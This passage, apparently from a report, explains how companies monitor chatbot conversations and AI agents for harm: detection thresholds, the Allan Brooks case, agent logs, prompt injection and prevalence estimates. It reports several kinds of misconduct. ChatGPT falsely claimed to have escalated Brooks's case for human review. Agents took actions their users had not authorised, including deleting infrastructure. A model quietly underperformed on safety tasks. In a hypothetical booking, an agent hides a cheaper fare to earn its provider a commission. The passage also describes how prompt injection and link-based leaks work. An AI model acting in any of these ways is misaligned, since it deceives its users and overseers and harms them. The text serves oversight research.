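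The paper presents this as a feasibility study, and the computation required would rise steeply in long conversations. Over 100 messages, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each new message processes 5,050 messages, compared with about 400 for a monitor that reads each new message and the three before it. Over 1,000 messages, the figures are about 500,000 and 4,000.

Even a monitor that reads a whole conversation can miss warning signs from earlier ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of risk. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. For example, if a man has written about ending his life, a note could lead ChatGPT to be more careful when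 he asks an ordinary-looking question about his medicines a few days later.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is a concern because a mistake in a note can affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so these figures don't show how often ChatGPT still responds badly. The notes cover only these acute dangers, not emotional reliance, which may be visible only over many conversations.

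### During the conversation or afterwards

A monitor that runs during a conversation can change the replies a user receives. OpenAI's classifiers can block a reply, and Anthropic can adjust how Claude responds to a message. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT switches models for individual messages and tells users only if they ask.

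Live monitoring requires a decision within moments, before anyone can know where the conversation is going. A later review can use a slower model, cover the whole conversation, and compare one month with the next. Phang and colleagues worked this way when they ran about 36 million classifications on more than three million ChatGPT conversations, without any person reading them. Such a review comes too late to help in the conversations it examines, but it can reveal slow changes and cases the company's live monitor missed.

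Live monitoring matters most in long conversations, where the chatbot itself becomes less reliable. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A separate classifier that reads only the last few messages can't be influenced by the hundreds before them, but it also can't detect a gradual change across the conversation.

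### Setting the threshold

A score becomes a flag when it reaches a threshold. Moore and colleagues set theirs at 7 for most of their definitions, and at 9 for those about suicide and violence, because they wanted fewer false flags. OpenAI, by contrast, said in August 2025 that it had failed to block some content because a classifier underestimated how severe it was, and that it was adjusting its thresholds.

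ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. If 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, as OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates, that is 1.8 million people. A monitor with a sensitivity of 95% would flag 1.71 million of them and miss 90,000. If its specificity were 99%, it would also flag 1% of the other 1,198.2 million users, or about 12 million people. Its precision would therefore be about 12.5%, meaning that only about one in eight of the 13.69 million people flagged would have shown these signs.

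The table shows how this changes with the threshold. The sensitivity and specificity pairs are invented, because the true relationship depends on the monitor.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 95% | 1.78 million | 18,000 | 59.9 million | 2.9% |
| Medium | 95% | 99% | 1.71 million | 90,000 | 12.0 million | 12.5% |
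| High | 80% | 99.9% | 1.44 million | 360,000 | 1.2 million | 54.6% |
| Very high | 60% | 99.99% | 1.08 million | 720,000 | 0.1 million | 90.0% |

Moving from the medium to the high threshold removes nine in ten false flags, but the monitor misses another 270,000 people a week. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the company does after a flag. According to an Anthropic help page, Claude sometimes shows a banner with crisis helplines. Showing it by mistake does very little harm, but mistakenly calling the person's family could do real damage. A company can use the same score for both, with a low threshold for the banner and a much higher one for the call.

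When a problem is rare, precision depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. Even if the monitor at the medium threshold caught every real case, precision would rise only from 12.5% to 13.1%.

A company can improve precision by sending the flagged conversations to a second, more careful monitor. Real cases make up 12.5% of that group instead of 0.15%, so the same error rate produces far fewer false alarms for each real case. If the second monitor had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it would confirm about 1.54 million real cases and 0.6 million false ones, which raises precision to 72%. It would also miss another 171,000 real cases. These figures hold only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, but a short story about a suicidal character might well mislead both of them.

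### How accurate the detectors are

Developers have published very little about how well their detectors work. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement reports that GPT-5's replies met the company's standards in 91% of deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, 92% of those about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and 97% of those about emotional reliance. These scores measure the model's replies, not how well OpenAI detects harmful conversations. OpenAI explains that, as in screening for a rare disease, it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but it doesn't publish its detector's precision or sensitivity. An article from Georgetown Law criticizes the company for not describing in detail how it identified the problematic exchanges.

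Moore and colleagues provide better evidence, because two of them read every message that their monitor flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts (62%). The monitor needed many rounds of revision to distinguish role-play from sincere statements. Euphemisms also cause it to miss sincere messages, because people have many indirect ways to mention suicide.

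These two percentages measure precision. The monitor's sensitivity is unknown because the researchers could not read all the messages it didn't flag. A large company has the same difficulty. In the medium row of the table, the 90,000 missed users are spread among nearly 1.19 billion unflagged users, so reviewers would have to check about 13,000 users to find one missed case.

The results allow a rough estimate of specificity. The monitor wrongly flagged 12 messages for suicidal thoughts. If about half of all the messages came from users, that is one false flag for about every 16,000 user messages. Someone who sent 100 messages in a week would then have about a 0.6% chance of a false flag, so the specificity per user would be about 99.4%. The 19 people in the study were far from typical, but the estimate suggests that the 99% in the example is realistic for a strict threshold. With 1.2 billion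 users, even a monitor with 99.4% specificity would wrongly flag about seven million people each week.

Moore and colleagues also checked a wider sample of 560 messages covering all 28 definitions. The monitor agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the monitor scored 0.57 against that majority, and the human raters scored 0.61 against each other. The two scores use slightly different statistics, but they suggest the monitor agreed with people almost as well as people agreed among themselves. The monitor had flagged half of the messages in the sample, so the 77.9% doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic, where nearly every message is harmless.

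### The Allan Brooks conversation

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with a small business and no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks talking with ChatGPT. It convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet. It also told him the fate of the world was in his hands and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency and other government bodies. According to Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025), the conversation took 300 hours and exceeded a million words. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, eventually helped him stop believing this.

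Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, describes checking them with safety classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had made public in March, two months before the conversation. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

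So OpenAI had helped build tools that could have detected the problem. Adler went further and told Nolan that the signal from these classifiers "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". His analysis can't establish this, because it can't show what OpenAI was running at the time. The company may have used these classifiers without acting on them, used different ones, or used none. Zeff notes that OpenAI had called the work with MIT a first step and had not committed to using the tools. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, adds that the company had not said whether it used them.

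The reported figures also don't show how well the classifiers would have separated Brooks from other users, because Adler chose a conversation he already knew was harmful and the figures include no comparison with ordinary ones. If the same classifier found unwavering agreement in 10% of the messages in a typical chat, 85% would be a very strong warning. If it found it in 70%, because ChatGPT agreed with nearly everyone, the company would have had to choose between flagging huge numbers of harmless conversations and setting a threshold so high that it might miss users like Brooks. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in their logs, but they too studied only people who had come to harm, and they say the things they looked for are not unique to delusional conversations.

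OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. There is some evidence that models have improved. In a test called DelusionEval, Stanford University researchers gave a range of models 589 conversation histories from people who had reported harm. Some behaviours linked to delusions were less common in newer and larger models, but rates remained high.

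ChatGPT also made false claims about reporting the conversation to OpenAI. At the end of the conversation, when Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report it. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". Hours later it added that it had submitted several critical flags, and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

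Brooks was suspicious enough to contact OpenAI's support team himself. He described a severe psychological impact and offered the full transcripts. The reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he asked support to send the case to the company's safety or legal staff, he received a general message about why users should approach ChatGPT critically. A more trusting user might never have written, believing that OpenAI already knew.

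When ChatGPT falsely claims to have filed a report, the claim should be fairly easy to detect. ChatGPT has no reporting function, so any such claim is false, and a monitor would not have to judge whether the user was deluded. Moore and colleagues' definitions include a similar item for chatbots that misrepresent what they can do.

### Why manipulation is harder to label

With self-harm, the strongest evidence is usually something the user says, and one sentence can be enough. Most manipulation leaves no such clear evidence. In the case of the woman who stopped answering her sister's calls, a monitor could scan all three months of messages and still miss the unanswered calls unless she mentioned them. Phang and colleagues similarly point out that harm from repeated interactions may not be visible from the conversations alone.

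It can also be unclear who is influencing whom. In the logs Moore and colleagues studied, messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. The chatbot may have kept people talking by declaring its love, or people who already wanted a long romantic conversation may have prompted it to do so. Phang and colleagues say it is difficult to distinguish a model that pushes someone into emotional use from one that enables what the person already wanted.

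A classifier can be no better than the labels people use to build and check it, and the Google DeepMind experiments showed that people label manipulation inconsistently. Experts also disagree about mental health. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether particular replies were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

This disagreement arises partly because the same words can help one person and harm another. "You've seen something that others missed" is useful encouragement for a student whose proof is correct, but it was dangerous for Brooks. Acknowledging painful feelings is often a good response to someone with suicidal thoughts, but the same warmth can strengthen a delusion. Phang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that urges a discouraged learner to keep practising a language with it. This influences what the learner wants to do and prolongs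 use of the product, but the learner had asked for help with learning the language. To label such a message correctly, an annotator would have to know what the user wanted, what was true, and how the rest of the user's life was going.

Companies can detect more harm by asking narrow questions with checkable answers, such as whether a chatbot tried to keep a user talking after they said goodbye, or whether a deadline in financial advice was real. These checks would have caught the budgeting agent's lie about the loan, but would have flagged none of the messages the woman received about her sister.

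## Monitoring what agents do on a user's behalf

An AI agent that acts on a user's behalf can cause harm that the user never sees, even if they read everything it writes to them. It might make a purchase, disclose a secret or send an email in the user's name. The conversation may look harmless throughout, so a company also has to monitor which pages the agent opens, what it types there, whom it writes to and what it pays.

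In late September 2026, Matt Robb of Toronto used Meta's agent, Muse, to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising anyone was coming. Muse's reply suggested Robb was home, but he was away, and the buyer left empty-handed after about 20 minutes. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, Robb says a standing setting for Marketplace messages let Muse do this, but he had expected it to ask him again before a visit.

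A classifier that looked for manipulation or distress would probably have found nothing wrong with those messages. Sellers often give buyers an address, and doing so here was a mistake only because Robb hadn't meant to allow it. To catch it, a monitor would have to compare each action with what the user had authorised, but the setting here apparently allowed more than Robb thought it did.

### Identifiers, live checks and logs

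*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assesses three ways to find out what agents are doing: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. All three rely mainly on the deployer, which can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while an airline or a bank sees only the requests the agent sends it.

An agent identifier is a marker that shows that an output came from an agent, and possibly which one. It could be a line of code in a request to a website or a watermark on an image. It could also link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's user, deployer, tools, permissions and past incidents. A bank could use the card to decide whether to accept a transfer, and a regulator investigating a scam complaint could use it to find the company responsible. But users can remove watermarks, and an agent that clicks through a website as a person would may send no identifier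 at all. An identifier also can't show whether an action was good for the user, because a correctly identified agent can still overpay for a purchase.

In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can stop them. For example, a deployer could hold any payment above a certain amount until the user approves it, much as a bank freezes an account when it suspects fraud. The deployer doesn't have to store anything, which suits customers who don't want it to keep records of their work. But the software has to decide at once, so Chan and colleagues expect real-time monitoring to work best for violations of clear rules, such as using a forbidden tool, leaking sensitive information or exceeding a usage limit. It may miss an agent booking an overpriced hotel room, because that breaks none of these rules.

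Activity logs are stored records of an agent's inputs and outputs. When harm becomes apparent, which may be months later, an investigator can use them to work out what happened. The deployer and the services the agent used each hold part of the record, and a regulator might obtain access to it. Chan and colleagues note that logs may have to outlast the agent itself, because a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory. A log is useless to an investigator if the company has deleted it or recorded too little. A very detailed log is expensive and reveals a lot about the user's life.

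These measures work only if someone acts on the information, as Chan's own summary of *Visibility into AI Agents* points out. They are also much less effective when people run agents on their own computers, because no deployer adds the identifier, checks the actions or keeps the log.

Companies have since adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI has gone furthest with logs for businesses. A December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes log files that business customers can export within minutes and nobody can alter afterwards. The UK's data protection regulator has said that OpenAI agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme for Dots, and made an almost identical statement about Muse. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* calls the scheme "lighter than it sounds".

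Identification has been more contentious, because some businesses want to recognise agents in order to block them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), which announced a way for agents to pay, asks businesses to make sure their payment and fraud systems recognise legitimate purchases by agents. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, reports that United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets, and that Amazon, Schwab and JPMorgan also block agents. If a business blocks every agent, developers have little reason to identify their agents honestly.

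### A flight booking that benefits the provider

In a hypothetical case, a woman asks her agent to book the cheapest return flight from Manchester to Lisbon with one checked bag. The company that provides the agent earns a 6% commission if she books through a partner travel site and nothing if she books with the airline. The agent finds a suitable flight for £148 on the airline's site and the same flight for £187 on the partner's. It tells her it has found a good fare of £187, she approves, and it pays. The provider earns £11.22, and she has spent £39 more than she needed to.

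A log of actions alone would show that the agent searched for flights, opened the partner's site, got the user's approval and paid £187. Every entry would be accurate, but none would show that a cheaper fare existed, so a reviewer would conclude that the agent had done its job.

| Log entry | What it contains here | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | The cheapest return flight with one bag | The standard for judging the booking |
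| Deployer's instructions and agent's notes | An instruction to prefer partner sites | A possible cause |
| Search results | The same flight for £148 and £187, bag included | The agent had seen the cheaper fare |
| Rejected options and reasons | The airline's site, "less reliable checkout" | A claim that someone can check |
| Message to the user | "A good fare of £187" | She never heard about the £148 fare |
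| Payment and commission | £187 paid, £11.22 earned | Who gained |

The search results are the most important entry, because they show that the agent passed over a cheaper fare for the same flight. They don't prove that the commission was the reason, since the airline's payment page may have failed or the agent may have misread the price of the bag. The agent's stated reason is weak evidence either way, because the models that Williams and colleagues trained wrote caring justifications for harmful advice.

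To test whether the commission and the instruction to prefer partners caused the agent's choice, the company could rerun the task with and without them, keeping the model, request, notes and search results the same. It would need many runs of each version, because a model can act differently each time. Suppose the agent chose the partner's site in 70 of 100 runs with the commission and the instruction, and in 40 of 100 without them. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The company would still need to explain why the agent chose the partner's site in those 40 runs, because the woman had asked for the cheapest fare.

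One explanation is that the model learned in training to favour the partner, in which case changing the instructions would not remove the preference. The company could test for this by swapping the two prices. An agent that looked for the cheapest fare would then always choose the partner's site, while an agent that misread prices would sometimes choose the more expensive fare, whichever site offered it. If the company's agent chose the partner's site nearly every time at £148 and still often chose it at £187, it would be favouring the partner.

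All of this is possible only if the company saved the pages as the agent saw them, because fares can change within hours, and kept the same version of the model. Even then, the log would not show a cheaper fare that the agent never looked for. If the agent had searched only the partner's site, someone would have had to run a separate search at the same time to find that fare. Poor effort is also hard for a monitor to notice. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors mostly missed a model doing worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

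Only the provider holds all of these records, and it also earned the commission. The airline doesn't know it lost a sale, and the partner sees an ordinary customer. Chan and colleagues warned that agents could subtly benefit their developers, much as large online platforms favour their own products. They class this among the harms that are most apparent across many cases. A loss of £39 is too small for most people to investigate, but a million such losses would total £39 million.

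### The safeguards in Dots and Muse

Each of OpenAI's Dots has its own web browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks the user by default before it opens a new website. When it needs to sign in, a separate model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the page before entering a password. The password goes straight to the browser, and the model that runs the agent doesn't receive it.

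Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that Dots are designed to ask before making a payment or a booking. The user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can set Custom Rules for their agent and that there is "a separate check before dots act".

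xAI's *Use Grok Bot* describes an equivalent check, in which an automatic reviewer looks at each action, such as running a command or using a connected app, just before the agent takes it. Most actions go ahead without asking the user. When one needs approval, the agent stops and shows a card with the proposed action and its details, sometimes with a warning that the action can't be reversed. Refusing blocks the proposed action but does not undo what the agent has already done.

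Purchases have the strictest controls. With ChatGPT Wallet, which is available only in the US, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The payment network then issues a token in place of the card, so neither the shop nor the agent receives the real card number. Constantin reports that each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. That record would help settle a dispute about an unauthorised purchase, but in the Lisbon case it would show that the woman had agreed to pay £187.

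Users can't yet set a spending limit and leave the agent to buy things within it. Constantin writes that OpenAI expects people to do this eventually, with limits on amounts, categories or time periods. A limit would stop one very large mistake, but an agent with a £250 limit could overpay by £39 many times. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now, so it doesn't have the incentive that the provider in the example has, at least not through the Wallet.

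Meta, which plans to fund Muse with a cut of transactions, also requires users to approve each purchase. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that this applies even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card. That rule did not cover Robb's case because Muse bought nothing. It gave away his address under a standing permission for messages, and a refund could not undo that.

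Users can also look at what their agent has done. In December 2026, Dots gained an Activity view where a user can select a task and see each step. This would help the woman in the Lisbon case only if the steps included the search results with the £148 fare. She also couldn't check the agent's notes, because OpenAI says users currently can't view or delete individual Dots memories. If the agent had noted that she didn't mind paying more for convenience, the note could affect every booking, and she would have no direct way to correct it.

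### Instructions hidden in web pages

Other people can also mislead an agent into harming its user. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or email that the agent is likely to read. A language model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as text, and it may treat the attacker's words as part of its task. Nolan (2025) gives the example of a page with instructions to share the user's emails, written in text that an agent can read but people can't see.

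An agent can leak a user's private information by opening a link, without sending a message. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser sends a website the full address it is requesting, which websites commonly record. If an attacker persuades an agent to put a private detail into the address, the site's owner receives it as soon as the agent opens the link. To the user, the agent appears to be reading a web page. OpenAI says it has built safeguards against such attacks.

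Published test results suggest that agents resist most attacks, but less reliably when they use tools. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct attacks, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI scored the largest version of the model at 1.000 against attacks through connectors (linked apps) and 0.910 against attacks through function calls, which the model uses to operate other software.

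If 0.910 is the share of attacks that the model resisted, about nine in 100 succeeded. An agent that met ten such attacks, each with an independent 9% chance of success, would have a 61% chance of falling for at least one (1 − 0.91¹⁰). Most web pages contain no attack, so the risk per page is lower than 9%. Real attackers can change their methods after a failure, so they may succeed more often than the attacks in a fixed test. The scores date from June 2026, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

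OpenAI says its defences for Dots reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it". Most companies use several defences at once, hoping that one will stop an attack another misses. Writing about an earlier OpenAI browser, the programmer Simon Willison worried that this approach creates a false sense of security, because someone will eventually succeed at an attack that is harder but still possible. His objection is strongest for attacks that can be repeated easily against millions of agents, and weaker for a single user, who benefits from every attack that fails.

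A monitor can look for a mismatch between the user's request and the agent's next action. If a user asks an agent to compare hotels and it starts searching the user's email for bank statements, the monitor can detect the problem without finding the hidden text. xAI's reviewer takes the user's request into account and does not count text from an email or web page as a request. Looking for mismatches works less well when the attack stays close to the task, for example by steering the agent to a particular hotel. To investigate such an attack afterwards, a reviewer would need the text of the pages the agent read as well as a list of its actions.

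Agents also exceed their permissions even when no attacker is involved. NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 took actions that users hadn't authorised more often than GPT-5.5 did, including deleting infrastructure and moving login details. OpenAI attributed this to the newer model's greater persistence. A defence that only looked for suspicious text in web pages would miss these cases, but checking the agent's actions might catch them.

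### Whether the user's approval is real oversight

Most of these safeguards end with a question to the user, which provides real oversight only if the user reads it, understands what it covers and has enough information to refuse.

People who receive many harmless approval requests may start to approve them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Suppose an agent asks its user for approval 20 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The user would see a harmful request about once every 50 days, and by then she would probably not read each request as carefully as she read the first.

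The evidence from current products is indirect and comes from how rarely they ask users for approval by default. Anthropic's browser side panel defaults to a mode in which Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when it judges that something needs approval. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* release notes describe a default that lets ChatGPT read from connected apps freely and ask only before important actions, such as those that reveal sensitive information or are hard to reverse. These defaults suggest the companies don't expect people to review everything, although the companies may also simply want convenient products. The defaults don't show how often users approve something harmful.

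A high approval rate doesn't show that users are checking an agent's requests. If they accept 99% of them, they may be careless, or the agent may nearly always be right. A company could find out by occasionally showing a request with a deliberate mistake, such as a total that doesn't match the basket, and cancelling the action whatever the user answered. If users refused only 30% of these requests, the company would know not to rely on them to catch mistakes. It would have to tell users about the tests in advance, which might make them more careful than usual.

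Asking less often may make people pay more attention to each request, but then software decides which actions they see. Some approvals also last longer than users may realise. When a Dots user approves a login, the agent stays signed in until the session expires, so one approval covers every visit until then. Robb similarly allowed Muse to reply to messages and was not asked again.

Companies have also asked users to watch the agent as it works. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent has a "watch mode" that requires supervision on certain sites, and the company told users of its Atlas browser to monitor the agent. Futurism criticised this because it meant watching an agent spend ten minutes on a simple task. Supervision makes sense for a bank transfer, but not for an agent like Dots or Muse, which is meant to work while its user is asleep.

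Even a careful user can judge only what is on the screen. In the Lisbon case, the woman would see a real flight, the correct total and her own card, so she would have no reason to refuse. If the screen also showed the £148 fare and the £11.22 commission, she could make an informed choice in a few seconds. But the provider designs the screen and would lose money by adding those two figures.

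## Measuring harm across all users

A company can estimate how common a harm is without acting on any individual case. It runs a detector over a sample of conversations, counts the ones flagged and corrects the total for the detector's known error rates. The estimate can be close even if the detector misclassifies many individual conversations.

The monitor with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flagged 67 of 1,000 conversations. If the true prevalence is p, the expected share of conversations flagged is 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.067 corrects for the monitor's errors and gives the correct prevalence of 2%.

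When a harm is rare, a small mistake about the monitor's error rate can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose a monitor flags 0.15% of users and the company assumes that every flag is correct. If the monitor wrongly flags one in 2,000 harmless users (0.05%), a third of the flags are false. Companies usually check for such errors by having people read a sample of the flagged conversations, which many users would not want.

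### How Clio summarises conversations

To study how people use Claude, Anthropic built Clio, a tool that uses language models instead of people to read conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a woman in Leeds asks Claude whether her husband Mark's late-night messages mean that he is having an affair.

1. Clio extracts features of the conversation, such as its length, language and topic. Software can count the turns, but a language model has to describe the topic, with instructions to leave out private details. Here it might write "interpreting a partner's messages".
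2. Clio converts each topic into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that topics with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then groups similar topics into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of the tool's privacy limits, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
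5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.
6. Clio arranges the clusters from broad to narrow, and analysts browse them on a map.

An analyst could learn that thousands of people ask about their partners' messages, and that the number is growing, without seeing anything about Leeds or Mark.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, no final cluster contained private information, although the method doesn't mathematically guarantee this.

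Clio can find problems that nobody thought to look for. It helped Anthropic discover a network of automated accounts producing spam, a pattern no single conversation would have revealed. But the minimum cluster size that protects privacy also removes the rarest problems. If a new fault harmed 30 people in a sample, Clio might discard the only cluster that showed it. The topic of a conversation also doesn't show whether the user was better or worse off afterwards.

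### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Researchers can add written definitions to Clio to look for a particular kind of harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?* with 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are false, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

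A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. They rated it as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, leaving a minor factual error uncorrected counts as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe. They also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

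| Type of distortion | Example of severe potential | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

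The last column amounts to about 720 conversations with signs of actual reality distortion and 270 with signs of action distortion. In some of those 270, people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then immediately regretted it and said it didn't sound like them. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because a user who regrets following advice may never return to say so. Most people who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

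The process classifies conversations in three stages. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discards irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rates the rest for potential harm, then checks those rated moderate or severe for signs of actual harm. The first stage kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "severe" counts as agreement when a person chose "moderate". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are not precise.

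An interaction can also have the potential for harm without causing any. If a busy man asks Claude to write a difficult message to his landlord, then reads it and sends it, he may have lost nothing. The researchers compare this to seeing a doctor, who has power over a patient's choices but may use it entirely in the patient's interest.

The study also found that moderate or severe potential appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so this analysis used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The rates rose sharply around June 2025, roughly when Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were released, but the rise continued over several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. A shift towards personal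 topics can't explain all of the increase, because the rates also rose within those topics.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for all three types of distortion. They also rated conversations more highly than average when there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell well below average only when there were signs, often including regret, of actual harm to users' value judgments or actions. These ratings are evidence from real users of the problem Williams and colleagues had simulated, in which people reward replies that harm them. The evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

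### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the percentage of ChatGPT users who show each of three kinds of warning signs in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported these percentages alongside ChatGPT's weekly user count, which was then more than 800 million. The last column converts each percentage to a number of people, assuming exactly 800 million users.

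| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. OpenAI appears not to have published newer estimates. ChatGPT now has 50% more weekly users, so the number of people in each row would also be 50% higher if the shares haven't changed.

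These figures depend heavily on whether they count users or messages. The share of users with signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages, so a company that wanted to play down the problem could truthfully report only the smaller number. A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would still be 0.15% if the same people showed suicidal signs every week, but almost 8% (52 × 0.15%) if they were different people each week. The true share must be somewhere between, and OpenAI could narrow the range by following anonymous accounts over time.

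OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change such low estimates substantially, and that its future figures may not be comparable with its current ones. A later drop could therefore come from a revised definition. To measure a trend, the company would have to apply the old and new definitions to the same conversations.

Most importantly, these are counts of people who show distress or attachment, not of people ChatGPT has harmed. OpenAI's estimates of how the model responds come closer to measuring the model's contribution to harm. OpenAI says an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in real conversations about severe mental health symptoms. The reduction was about the same for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so the number of bad replies that remained is unknown.

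### Harm from the agent and distress that users bring

If 0.15% of users show signs of being suicidal, ChatGPT may have made some of them worse, helped others, and had no effect on the rest. Counting these users doesn't show how many are in each group. To find out, a company would need to know how the same people would have fared with a different chatbot or none.

In a 2025 study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang and colleagues compared heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with a random sample of its users. Most heavy users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional signs, but the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. The researchers then followed heavy users for up to three months. Emotional signs mostly stayed level or declined, though they increased for a small group. From observation alone, the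 researchers couldn't tell whether the model had caused the increase or whether it came from an event in those people's lives, such as a divorce.

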